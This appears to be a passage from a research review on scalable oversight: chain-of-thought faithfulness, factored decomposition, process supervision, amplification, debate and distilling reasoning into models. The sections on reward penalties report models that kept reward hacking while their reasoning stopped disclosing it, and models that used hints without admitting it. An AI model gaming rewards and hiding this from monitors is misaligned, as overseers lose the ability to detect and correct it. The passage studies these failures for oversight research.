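Separate contexts should help for two reasons. A call can't be swayed by the user's opinion if it receives only the question about The Shins, just as the helper receives only 47 × 30. Later subquestions also often copy earlier subanswers word for word, so changing a subanswer changes the subquestions that copy it. This protection is incomplete because the final call receives the original question and may still answer without using the dates.

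| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when the right answer to every example is "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

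To compute the truncation score, the researchers cut each record after every step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. The score is higher when the model needed more of the reasoning to reach that answer.

Comparing the two forms of decomposition separates the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of separate contexts. The format alone tripled the share of answers that changed when an error was inserted, and separate contexts increased it only slightly more. In the truncation test, the format made almost no difference, while separate contexts nearly doubled the score. Separate contexts also accounted for all of the protection against the user's suggestion. When the model wrote its subquestions and subanswers in a single text, the suggestion reduced accuracy more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. Factored decomposition still lost 9.2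 points, probably through the calls that include the original question. In the last test, the methods barely differed, and the researchers attributed the small gain to noise.

Self-correction may also explain part of the gap on inserted errors. After inserting a mistake, the researchers had the model rewrite the steps that followed. A model that notices the mistake and repairs it keeps its original answer, and the test then counts it as having ignored its reasoning. A model writing a free-form chain of thought has more room to correct itself than one answering a single subquestion, so the test could overstate how unfaithful chain of thought is.

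Factored decomposition was also less accurate than chain of thought. With the same worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% of the questions right. Chain of thought added 6.3 points and factored decomposition added 2.1, so two thirds of the benefit of reasoning disappeared. Badly phrased subquestions may explain some of the loss. Sometimes a call could not answer its subquestion because necessary context was missing, and the model asked again without fixing the wording. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training a model to decompose questions might close the gap, but they did not try it. They also tested only one model, and had no independent record of its actual reasoning to compare with the written version.

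### Measurements on reasoning models

Claude 1.3 predates reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Recent studies of those models have mostly given them hints, like the professor's opinion in the DeepSeek-14B experiment, and counted how often a model that follows a hint mentions it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that three reasoning models acknowledged hints much more reliably than comparable non-reasoning models, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that all the questions came from a single collection. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) was less encouraging. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

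Faithfulness also varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's test of 12 openly available models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, whose scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than parameter count did.

Other researchers look for the point in a chain of thought where the steps stop affecting the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps in a model's reasoning on bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic problems that the model had answered correctly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* summarises this line of work as showing that the steps' causal influence vanishes about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. The last steps are often the tidiest and easiest to check, but on these tasks they had little effect on the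 answer.

These percentages can't be compared directly because the tests measure different things. A hint test measures how often the model mentions the hint, while a corruption test measures how much the answer changes when the written steps are altered. A model that always mentioned the professor's opinion would do well on the hint test even if it ignored every calculation it wrote down.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between decomposition and chain of thought on reasoning models. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which cites the 2023 paper, still lists answering subproblems separately among the ways to improve faithfulness. Part of the 2023 result should carry over to any model, since a call that doesn't include the user's opinion can't be swayed by it. The rest could have changed in either direction. A stronger model may write better subquestions, which would reduce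 the loss of accuracy, but it may also have less need for the answers to them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reason to worry that a model's written steps may not have produced its answer. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models solve more without written steps when initial training makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase control. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but OpenAI expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its tests of frontier models.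 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

In amplification, the main risk is again that H' ignores the replies because it can answer without them. Each time a developer starts using a new model as H', they could run the inserted-error test on a sample of trees instead of relying on results from an older model.

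### Rewarding correct steps

Developers can also use what the overseer finds in the steps to train the model, by rewarding good steps or penalising bad ones. The earliest such experiments involved mathematics.

"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback", by Uesato and colleagues in 2022, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school-level problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on the steps, and needed fewer labels. But getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or a learned scorer that approximated such feedback. The researchers reduced the error rate on final answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among problems with a right final answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

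The following year, "Let's Verify Step by Step", by Lightman and colleagues, tested scorers on competition problems, with 1,860 candidate solutions to each. The scorer trained on individual steps chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. It also favored process supervision because the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

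The experiment doesn't test that last claim. The scorers selected from solutions that a separate model had already written, and that model did not learn from their choices. A model trained for a long time against a step scorer has more opportunity to find the scorer's mistakes. Both studies also measured whether the steps were correct, not whether the answer depended on them.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

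Google has since described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought, which had disclosed the behaviour (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut that the designers did not intend, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem.

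Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. At the start, the model did not mention the hack in 11.2% of the cases where it used one, and by the end this had risen to 36.4%.

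If the run began with 1,000 hacks and the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Hacks the model discussed would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was hacking more.

Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger runs. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, so it seems fairly clear that the penalty made the model stop discussing it. It is less certain that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because the quoted passage does not compare the amount of hacking in the two runs.

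*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that a model's reasoning often stated outright that it intended to subvert a task, and that GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, could detect reward hacking very effectively by reading that reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, moderate training improved the model's behaviour, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the penalty worked. With more training, the model went on hacking, but its reasoning stopped revealing the intention.

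### Whether to train on what inspection finds

Andreas Stuhlmüller argues for training on the reasoning because he sees alignment as a property of how a system makes decisions. Training on results leaves that process unobserved and controls it only indirectly. He thinks tools for looking inside a model would help diagnose failures, but unless developers can also use those tools in training, their systems might still be hard to align. He would rather supervise the reasoning itself, so that a bad outcome could happen only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. He considers this a better starting point, but far from a guarantee.

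The case against penalising admissions of hacking begins with their value as evidence. If the reward never depends on what the chain of thought discloses, the model gains nothing directly by leaving things out, so an admission remains informative. Once developers penalise admissions, a clean chain of thought could mean either that the model has stopped hacking or that it has stopped mentioning it. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning and gives the accidental run as an example of why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many co-signatories include researchers from competing laboratories, calls monitoring through written reasoning a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

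However, a model's reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer even when training does not penalise what the model writes there. In another part of its 2025 study, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to take the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time, although nobody had penalised them for admitting it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related result. When training included a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, the model still learned to hack, while its chain of thought described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

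*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) offers an incentive-based explanation. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 6 points and a forbidden shortcut earns 10, and a monitor catches the shortcut one time in five and deducts 10 points. The shortcut is then worth 8 points on average, so training favours it and whatever reasoning tends to come before it. A chain of thought that finds an excuse for the shortcut leads to more reward than one that concludes the rule applies, even if no grader reads either.

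Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training that rewards correct answers makes reasoning more faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which rewarding correct answers alone reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. When Anthropic trained a model on difficult problems in the same general way, faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. The two experiments used different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Neither suggests that rewarding correct answers is enough to produce faithful reasoning.

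The two camps are closer when the reward is for correctness. To earn a reward for 47 × 6, a model has to write 282, which a grader can check with a calculator. But if a model is penalised for revealing a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the written steps. Leaving it out is often the smaller change, and it preserves the reward that the shortcut earns. Rewarding a step for being correct therefore differs from penalising it for what it reveals, and the mathematics experiments do not conflict with Google's.

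That difference depends on the grader being able to check the step. If a model forecasts that a hospital station would attract 9,000 extra riders a day, a grader who can't test the forecast can only reward it for looking well supported. If the model adds "this figure is mostly guesswork", it may lose marks for being candid, even though the developers meant to reward good forecasting, and further training will tend to remove the remark. Graders also can't test much of the work for which people want scalable oversight.

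Developers can also act on what they read without putting it into the reward. If a chain of thought shows that a model is passing tests by a shortcut, they can repair the tests, as Ought's developers repaired their paragraph selector after reading its traces. The shortcut then stops earning reward whether or not the model mentions it. This addresses part of Stuhlmüller's concern, since inspection does change what the model learns. Such repairs are slower than an automatic penalty and work only on problems that someone has noticed and knows how to fix. Developers who repeatedly discard models whose reasoning looks bad also select for reasoning that looks good, though much more weakly than a reward on every run would.

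*Position* (2026) proposes training for faithfulness directly, by turning the tests into rewards. Suppose a model recommends a transit design and writes that construction cost was the deciding factor. The trainer changes the construction cost in the prompt and asks again. If the recommendation changes as the stated reason implies, the model earns a reward. Because the reward depends on whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour, leaving out the real reason puts the model at a disadvantage, at least when the trainer varies that reason. The paper cites a similar 2025 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who first trained a model to acknowledge hints and then rewarded it for exploiting new ones. Only 6% of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage.

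A model could still learn to give reasons that stay consistent with its answers under the changes a trainer usually makes. If the trainer varies the plans' cost and ridership but never the name of the consultant who prepared them, a model influenced by the name would pass every test.

In amplification, each copy of the model may write a private chain of thought, but only its reply reaches the rest of the tree, so training replies to be correct changes the computation itself. The developer can also leave the private reasoning out of the reward so that it stays useful to a monitor. The incentives that *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* describes would still affect that reasoning through the replies. But a shortcut helps very little when a copy is asked only for 47 × 30, and the grader can check the reply without reading the reasoning.

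## What happens when the steps are trained into the model

In amplification, the replies to 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 exist only while H' is building the tree. Once X can answer 47 × 36 on its own, nobody needs to ask it those subquestions. Christiano and colleagues described the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training", and expected that the procedure X learns would generally not mirror it. They considered this an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole, and X can learn shortcuts that treat it as a whole.

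### What X learns in place of the tree

Their permutation puzzle suggests how far the learned procedure can be from the tree. To find where 63 applications of a permutation lead, the decomposition uses two subquestions, each covering 31 applications, and one final look-up. The second subquestion starts where the first ended. Fully expanded, this tree contains 63 look-ups, each starting where the previous one ended. X is a small network with six layers that process the permutation before it receives a question and three that answer the question. Nine layers are very unlikely to make 63 look-ups one after another, so X has probably learned a shorter method. For example, it may use the first six layers to work out where several applications lead, so that answering each question takes only a few steps. The experiment measured whether X's answers were right but did not examine how X computed them.

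In the other four puzzles, X had to evaluate a variable at the end of a series of assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find which labelled group a point belongs to. Running any of the decompositions directly as a program would be inefficient. The puzzles needed relatively few examples of splitting, but Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more. They still expect splitting to be easier to learn than answering, because splitting a question with X's help can't be harder than answering it without that help.

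Each round of training splits a question only once, so the loop never produces a complete tree for a hard question. When H' splits a question about 63 applications of a permutation and asks X about 31, X answers directly because it learned to answer such questions earlier. A developer who saved every exchange would therefore have a one-level tree for each question about 63 applications. The trees for 31 applications would be separate records, mostly about other permutations and answered by other versions of X.

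### Ways of using a trained debater

Debate places just as few restrictions on how an agent works internally. Irving and colleagues compare it with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's training searches the tree of possible moves, but the design of its network is unrelated to that tree. The network can propose a move without playing out the game, and a trained debater can likewise state an answer without arguing for it.

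In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving described several ways to use such a debater. The quickest is to ask for its first move, which is its answer, and trust it. This produces the most efficient autonomous agent but leaves no argument to read. A slower option is to have the agents play perhaps 1,000 debates, with a model that predicts human verdicts as the judge, and use the results to choose an answer, much as playing out many games from one position helps to choose a Go move. These debates produce transcripts, but nobody has to read them. Irving was most interested in having the user judge a few debates and explore the parts of the argument that matter to them, because the user then learns why an answer might be right.

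He thought the choice should depend on the task. He didn't want developers to put very capable systems straight into work that needs split-second reactions, such as driving. He hoped developers would use these systems for slower questions, where people can wait a minute for a debate. Even then, he acknowledged, a debater's arguments may be rationalisations that differ from its reasons for the answer.

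*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a later design in which human judges take part only in training, but the models continue to debate afterward. When someone asks a question, model A answers, and the user trusts the answer unless model B points out a flaw. In one of the paper's protocols, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps for a problem that takes T steps to solve. For a million-step problem, the logarithm is about 20, so the debate takes perhaps 20 times as many steps as the solution alone, ignoring constant factors.

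Their guarantees hold only if the models can write out reasoning that people could check in full with enough care. A debater that has absorbed an ability so thoroughly that it can no longer write out such reasoning doesn't meet this requirement, however good its answers are.

### Asking again

An overseer who has only the trained X can still ask it more questions. X had to learn to answer the subquestions as well as the main questions, because H' depends on those answers. Christiano and colleagues chose their training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often. An overseer who doubts that 47 × 36 is 1692 can therefore ask X for 47 × 30 and 47 × 6. If the two answers don't add up to 1692, at least one of X's three answers is wrong.

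The distance puzzle shows what this can achieve at best. Suppose X says that the shortest route from s to t has five links. The overseer asks for the first point on the route, and X names v. The overseer confirms on the map that a link runs from s to v, then asks for the distance from v to t. Any reply other than four contradicts X's first answer. The decomposer made similar checks during training and returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent. If the overseer continues from v in the same way, they get a list of five links that anyone can check against the map. A list that matches the map proves that a five-link route exists, regardless of how X arrived at the number, but not that it is the shortest route.

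Where there is no map to check against, consistent replies are weaker evidence. Training adjusts X to match the answers H' builds from X's own replies, so it pushes the answers towards agreement whether or not they are right. If X has learned that 47 × 6 is 272, training teaches it that 47 × 36 is 1682. An overseer who asks again about 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 gets 1410 and 272, which add up to 1682. Asking again is better at exposing places where X does not yet match the combination of H' and X that it is learning to imitate. There were always some in the permutation puzzle, where X remained less accurate than that combination.

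The steps in a rebuilt tree also did not produce the original answer, even if they are recorded, readable and checkable. X had already output 1692 before anyone asked it for 1410. The same problem arises with language models that can answer with or without written reasoning. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes training a model on a mixture of full reasoning and bare answers, then instructing it either to answer directly or to think first. If a user gets a direct answer and then asks the model to think, the reasoning it writes is for the second answer. The model may have reached the first answer differently, even if the two agree.

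An overseer can get around this by throwing away X's first answer and using the one that comes out of the rebuilt tree. That answer depends on the recorded steps if whoever combines the replies uses them, although each leaf remains a black box. In the permutation puzzle, it would also have been slightly more accurate. But rebuilding the tree uses the computation that distillation was supposed to save. One level of splitting took between 3 and 10 calls to each of X and H', so a second level could bring the total to around 100 each. The developer also has to keep H', or have someone else who can split the questions.

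### Removing written steps one at a time

X never sees the working behind its training answers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) teach a language model to write out its working and then to do without it. They first train the model to write both the working and the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360, from 12 × 4 and 12 × 30, and the answer is 408. They then delete the first symbol of the working from the training examples, continue training, delete the next symbol, and repeat until only the question and answer remain.

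Let x be the question, z₁ to z_m the symbols of the working, and y the answer. When s symbols have gone, training minimises

−log P(y, z_{s+1}, ..., z_m | x).

The model has to predict all of the working at the start, when s is 0, and only the answer by the end, when s equals m. Deng and colleagues call this stepwise internalisation. They reasoned that written steps show a model how to solve the problem during training and give it scratch space when it is in use. They expected the model's internal states to be able to replace the written scratch space.

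The main test used GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that was already old in 2024. The table shows its accuracy at multiplying two numbers of equal length.

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its working | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never sees any working | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Working removed step by step | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

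The written steps for multiplying nine-digit numbers typically take up 246 tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The model trained to answer without writing these steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. Its output contains none of the partial products that an overseer could have checked. To find out whether it still computes them, researchers would have to examine its activations, as they have since done with a small multiplication model.

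The removal has to be gradual. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 gave worse results, and so did deleting from the end of the working instead of the beginning. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not internalize all the steps, but stopping the removal partway gave an accuracy above 70% at four times the speed of full working. The resulting model still writes the later steps but omits the early ones. An overseer could therefore find every written line correct without seeing part of the calculation.

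Stepwise internalisation worked less well on school-level word problems. Mistral 7B, with about seven billion parameters, solved 68% of them with written steps, 38% when trained without any, and 51% after internalisation, so it kept a little under half of the benefit. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 74% with written steps, 28% when trained without any, and only 31% after internalisation. These results are too old to show how much current models could internalise, but they show that success with multiplication doesn't automatically carry over to less regular reasoning.

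Amplification gives X less information to learn from than stepwise internalisation does. X's training examples look like those in the second row of the table, where the model failed. But X has the advantage of learning the easier questions first, and H' builds the answers to harder questions from the answers to easier ones. X can learn the structure of a task this way without seeing the working for any question.

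*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) proves that absorption can work for one task, called k-parity. The input is a row of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, but the learner isn't told which k. If the four relevant numbers are −1, 1, −1 and −1, the written steps multiply them in pairs to get −1 and 1, then multiply those to get −1. When n and k are large, standard training methods can't teach a model to do this from answers alone with a feasible amount of data, because getting some of the relevant positions right gives almost no clue to the rest. Showing the model the intermediate products makes the problem manageable.

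Huang and colleagues remove the working one level of the tree at a time. With 16 relevant numbers there are 15 products on four levels, so removal takes four training stages instead of about 15. They prove that a simplified transformer (the type of network behind current language models) can learn the task this way from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with n, as it can when it writes the steps out. In a test with 30 inputs, 16 of them relevant, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy. Its error jumped each time a level was removed from the training data, then fell back to almost zero.

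In this network, the absorbed steps mirrored the written ones. Each layer handled one level of the tree, and for each product on that level, the network attended to the two numbers to multiply. But the designers imposed most of this arrangement. They assigned each level to a layer, prevented the network from looking at later levels, and reserved a blank position for every intermediate product. The network still had to learn which numbers to multiply together. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the expectation that X will solve problems in its own way, since ordinary amplification doesn't make X follow the tree's structure.

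### Absorbing a debate

Developers can also train one model on the debates of several. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of a model work on the same problem. In each round, every copy read the others' reasoning from the previous round and revised its own, until they agreed or ran out of rounds. This is more cooperative than the debate game of Irving and colleagues, and it has no judge. The researchers used an answer key to choose which reasoning to keep for training, and favoured cases in which a copy had corrected a mistake of its own after criticism.

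They then trained smaller models in three ways. In the simplest, the smaller models imitated the successful reasoning. In another, a stronger model extracted up to three different correct solutions from each debate, and the smaller model learned from all of them. The third trained a scorer for individual reasoning steps and used its scores as a reward. This method gave the most consistent improvements. The problems covered mathematics and medical knowledge, with further tests on long documents and summaries.

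On average, the trained models did 4.8% better than a single agent without this training and slightly worse than the full debate. Average gains were 4% to 6% on the kinds of problems used in training but only 1% to 3% on unfamiliar ones, and some gains were negligible. When the researchers replaced the debate with two other ways of combining agents, the best result for an eight-billion-parameter model on school mathematics was 88.58%, up from 88.17%.

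Luo and colleagues give reduced computation as one of their main reasons for training the steps into the model. If five agents debate for three rounds, they write 15 pieces of reasoning, and in each round after the first, each agent also reads the other four agents' reasoning. When every agent reads every other, the reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The trained model writes one piece of reasoning and reads none from other agents.

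An overseer can still read the reasoning that the trained model writes out. A language model graded this text higher after training, and the average score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to as much as 4.07. But the grader saw only the text, which doesn't show whether a written check affected the answer. Training also removes the separation between agents. In a debate, an agent with its own line of reasoning can point out what another has overlooked, whereas the trained model writes both the claim and the check in the same context. In tests by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, separate contexts protected against a user's misleading suggestion, so training a debate into one model may produce more visible checking that is less independent.

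A fast system can also write out its decomposition. The quick mode of *PRIME* (2025) writes subquestions and answers in a single output. A separate agent then checks them for flaws and decides whether the question needs slower treatment. This keeps the steps readable but makes the answer longer. However, all the steps share one context, so the second agent has to catch any bias that runs through them.

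### Moving the ability into code

Training steps into parameters is one way to avoid repeating slow reasoning. Another is to have the model write a program. The multiplication tree could become this:

```
def multiply(a, b):
    units = b % 10
    tens = b - units
    return a * tens + a * units
```

To multiply 47 by 36, the program computes 1410 and 282 and adds them. It runs without a language model, and the split into tens and units is still readable.

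*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) applied this idea to 27 control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Pong. For each task, a language model started with a simple working program and repeatedly tested and revised it. The final program then had to perform the task without the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204 and Claude Opus 5's final programs averaged 0.728. The best conventional method in the comparison, which trained small neural networks by trial and error, scored 0.656. Building the programs took 23 hours, compared with about 5 for the networks, but the programs completed the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the networks took 147 seconds on a graphics card.

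The savings over using a language model directly are far larger. The researchers had one model, GLM-5.3, choose every movement in a single round of pole balancing. It got a perfect score, but its 500 decisions took 9.4 hours. The same model spent 38 hours developing programs for all 27 tasks, or about 1.4 hours per task. If the pole-balancing program took about that long to develop, developing it was faster than having the model play one round directly.

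Unlike parameters or a chain of thought, a program's code gives an overseer a complete record of the rules that actually determine what the system does. Zheng and colleagues prohibited loading pretrained weights, calling external modules, and looking up answers by test case, so that a program's ability could not come from something unreadable.

Zheng and colleagues describe the logic as explicit and interpretable, but their scores measure how well the programs perform, not whether people can follow them. A program can be hard to follow if it has many special cases. It can also contain numbers that the model found by experiment. A reader may see that the cart changes direction at a certain angle without being able to tell why that angle works. About 48% of the revisions changed only such numbers. Changes to the program's structure succeeded about as often but achieved more. The median successful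 one contributed 9.3% of a run's total improvement, compared with 1.4% for a change to the numbers. This suggests that much of the programs' ability comes from their rules, which are easier to read than the numbers.

The approach needs a task with well-defined inputs and an automatic score, such as pole balancing. A program for choosing between transit designs would need numbers for ridership, cost and disruption, and the difficult judgements would go into producing those numbers before the program ran.

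### The pressure towards absorption

Each of these savings gives developers a reason to get rid of written steps. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued in 2022 that developers also have a more general reason to do so. A developer may start with a system whose parts have clear jobs, but training all the parts together on any one measure of performance will almost always improve that measure. Soon nobody can interpret the parts separately, as with MuZero's three networks.

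One of their examples is a system that answers questions by searching the web. Separate networks write the search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them, and each learns from human demonstrations of its own task. A developer could instead train the query writer on how highly people rate the final answers, as OpenAI did with a system called WebGPT. Ratings might then rise because the queries find better evidence or because they find pages that make an answer sound convincing, and the developer couldn't tell which from the ratings alone.

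Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that systems with meaningful parts could learn to protect themselves. Suppose one part of such a system proposes adjusting the network that forecasts ridership to make the final transit recommendations score better. The proposal must include reasons, which another part evaluates. That part rejects the change because the network would no longer have the clear job of forecasting ridership. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that this works only within an individual system and assumes a fairly sharp line between parts that have a clear job and parts that don't. A competitor could still build a system without such a rule. They therefore thought that staying with meaningful parts would be harder than drifting towards training everything together.

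They also described a compromise that would suit amplification. To rank search results, a developer could split the judgement into questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and distil the work on each question into its own network. Each network's internal reasoning would be opaque, but the answer it passed to the next stage would be readable. For 47 × 36, one network might learn to multiply by tens and another by single digits, while the addition stayed visible. This would make each stage faster and keep the top of the tree readable, but it would give up the shortcuts across the whole problem that Christiano and colleagues considered important to making their method widely applicable.

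Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had similarly worried that amplification would lose too much efficiency through decomposition to compete with unsafe methods. Debate leaves the design of the agents unrestricted partly for this reason. If a safe system needs 100 calls for an answer that a rival produces in one, many developers will choose the rival. Letting the trained model answer alone closes that gap, but also removes the steps an overseer could have read.

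The strength of this argument depends on how often a system repeats a task. A controller that makes 500 decisions in a single round can't build a tree for each one, but a city chooses a transit design once in many years, and a few thousand model calls would cost almost nothing compared with the construction. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to supervising the process for the most important uses, provided someone had already worked out how to do it well. They also thought norms and laws, perhaps modelled on existing rules about algorithmic transparency, could help.

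In 2022 they thought systems with meaningful parts were ahead, because most software used little machine learning, mainly for small, well-understood steps such as ranking. They also warned that end-to-end training had already beaten more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. The warning has held up better than their view of which systems were ahead, because today's AI assistants and agents rely mostly on one general model, and developers train much of its behaviour on results.

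Developers have kept written reasoning through this change mainly because it makes models more accurate. Mistral 7B's accuracy on word problems fell 17 percentage points when it stopped writing its steps. Luo and colleagues kept the reasoning in their training data after models trained only on final answers generalised poorly in a pilot study. For the same reason, developers accept the extra computation that long chains of thought require, so overseers can still read the reasoning even where nobody chose the method for its transparency. Developers will have less reason to keep written reasoning as models get better at solving problems without it.

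## Knowledge that no written step states

However far H splits a question, the tree ends in leaves that a copy of X answers directly. This matters little for a leaf like 47 × 6, because anyone can check that the answer is 282. Other leaves depend on what X learned from data, and nobody may ever have written down a derivation of that knowledge. Unlike the steps of an amplification tree, which existed in writing before training built them into X, a pattern that X picked up from thousands of examples was never written down.

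Suppose that X has learned from 200,000 chest scans, each with the patient's diagnosis five years later. A doctor has a new scan with a small spot on it and splits the question into parts:

```
Is the spot cancerous?
├── Is it wider than 8 mm?           no
├── Has it grown since last year?    no
└── Does it have irregular edges?    no
```

The doctor can confirm all three answers, and together they suggest that the spot is harmless. But when the doctor asks X the top question directly, X puts the chance of cancer at 80%, and a biopsy finds cancer. About four in five of the spots that X rates at 80% are cancerous. The only reason X can give for its answer is that the spot resembles cancers in its data.

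That track record is a good reason to trust X, but it exists only because biopsies and later diagnoses supply the correct answers. A city choosing between transit designs has no comparable record, so if X recommends one because it resembles successful designs, the planners have no way to check whether that recommendation is sound.

Debate also has trouble with this kind of knowledge, as Beth Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). Alice might say that certain physics problems are easier to solve with conservation of energy than by adding up forces, simply because that has worked better on the problems she has seen. Bob says the opposite. In principle, Alice could claim that her approach did better on each half of the past problems, Bob could challenge one half, and they could continue down to a single problem. But they would have to go back over the data every time such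 a claim came up, which Barnes considers impractical. The scan is a harder case because X, unlike Alice, can't state the pattern it relies on, so Bob has nothing to test.

### Limiting the opaque computation in each step

One response to opaque leaves is to make them small. Ought argues that overseers are better placed to know what the parts of a system are doing when they limit each part's black-box computation and the unreadable information that passes between parts. A copy of X that receives only 47 × 30 and returns a number has little room for a hidden plan. Ought worries most about models that could conceal something like a whole new branch of science that people can't follow, and expects this to be less likely when each part has limited computation and memory. On this view, better decomposition also reduces reliance on tools for reading activations.

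However, some judgements don't split into smaller questions. If the doctor cuts the scan into 100 squares and asks about each one, any pattern that spans several squares is lost. Splitting by features, as in the tree above, finds only the features that someone thought to name. The doctor can keep X's accuracy by asking about the whole scan at once, but then the judgement is made in a single leaf.

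Small steps also limit computation more than knowledge. Even a quick answer uses parameters trained on all 200,000 scans, so a leaf can be short and still depend on something no overseer has seen. Ought claims only that decomposition helps at the margin. That seems right, because decomposition narrows where opaque judgements occur and works best on tasks that people already know how to divide.

### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

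The scan example assumes that a model can recognise something without being able to explain it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how often this happens. They trained language models at OpenAI to summarise a particular aspect of a text, judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and write a critique describing one. The same model learned all these tasks, so the critic should have had access to whatever the summariser had learned.

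Labellers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. When a summary contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers, labellers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without that help.

To find out whether the critiques conveyed everything the model could detect, the researchers compared two ways of choosing between answers:

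1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To measure detection, they keep the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
3. To measure critique, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how valid and serious each criticism is, and they keep the answer with the less serious problem.
4. They compare the quality of the answers that each method keeps.

If detection leads to better choices, the model's yes-or-no judgement used information that its critiques didn't convey. The differences can't be large, because even a perfect choice between two answers beats a random one at most 75% of the time. In tasks other than summarisation, a program with the correct answers replaced the human judge.

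| Task | What a critique has to state | Better choices came from |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw in the summary | Detection |
| 3-SAT: finding true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions | A condition that the values break | Detection |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| RACE: reading-comprehension questions | A wrong answer and the right one | Critique |

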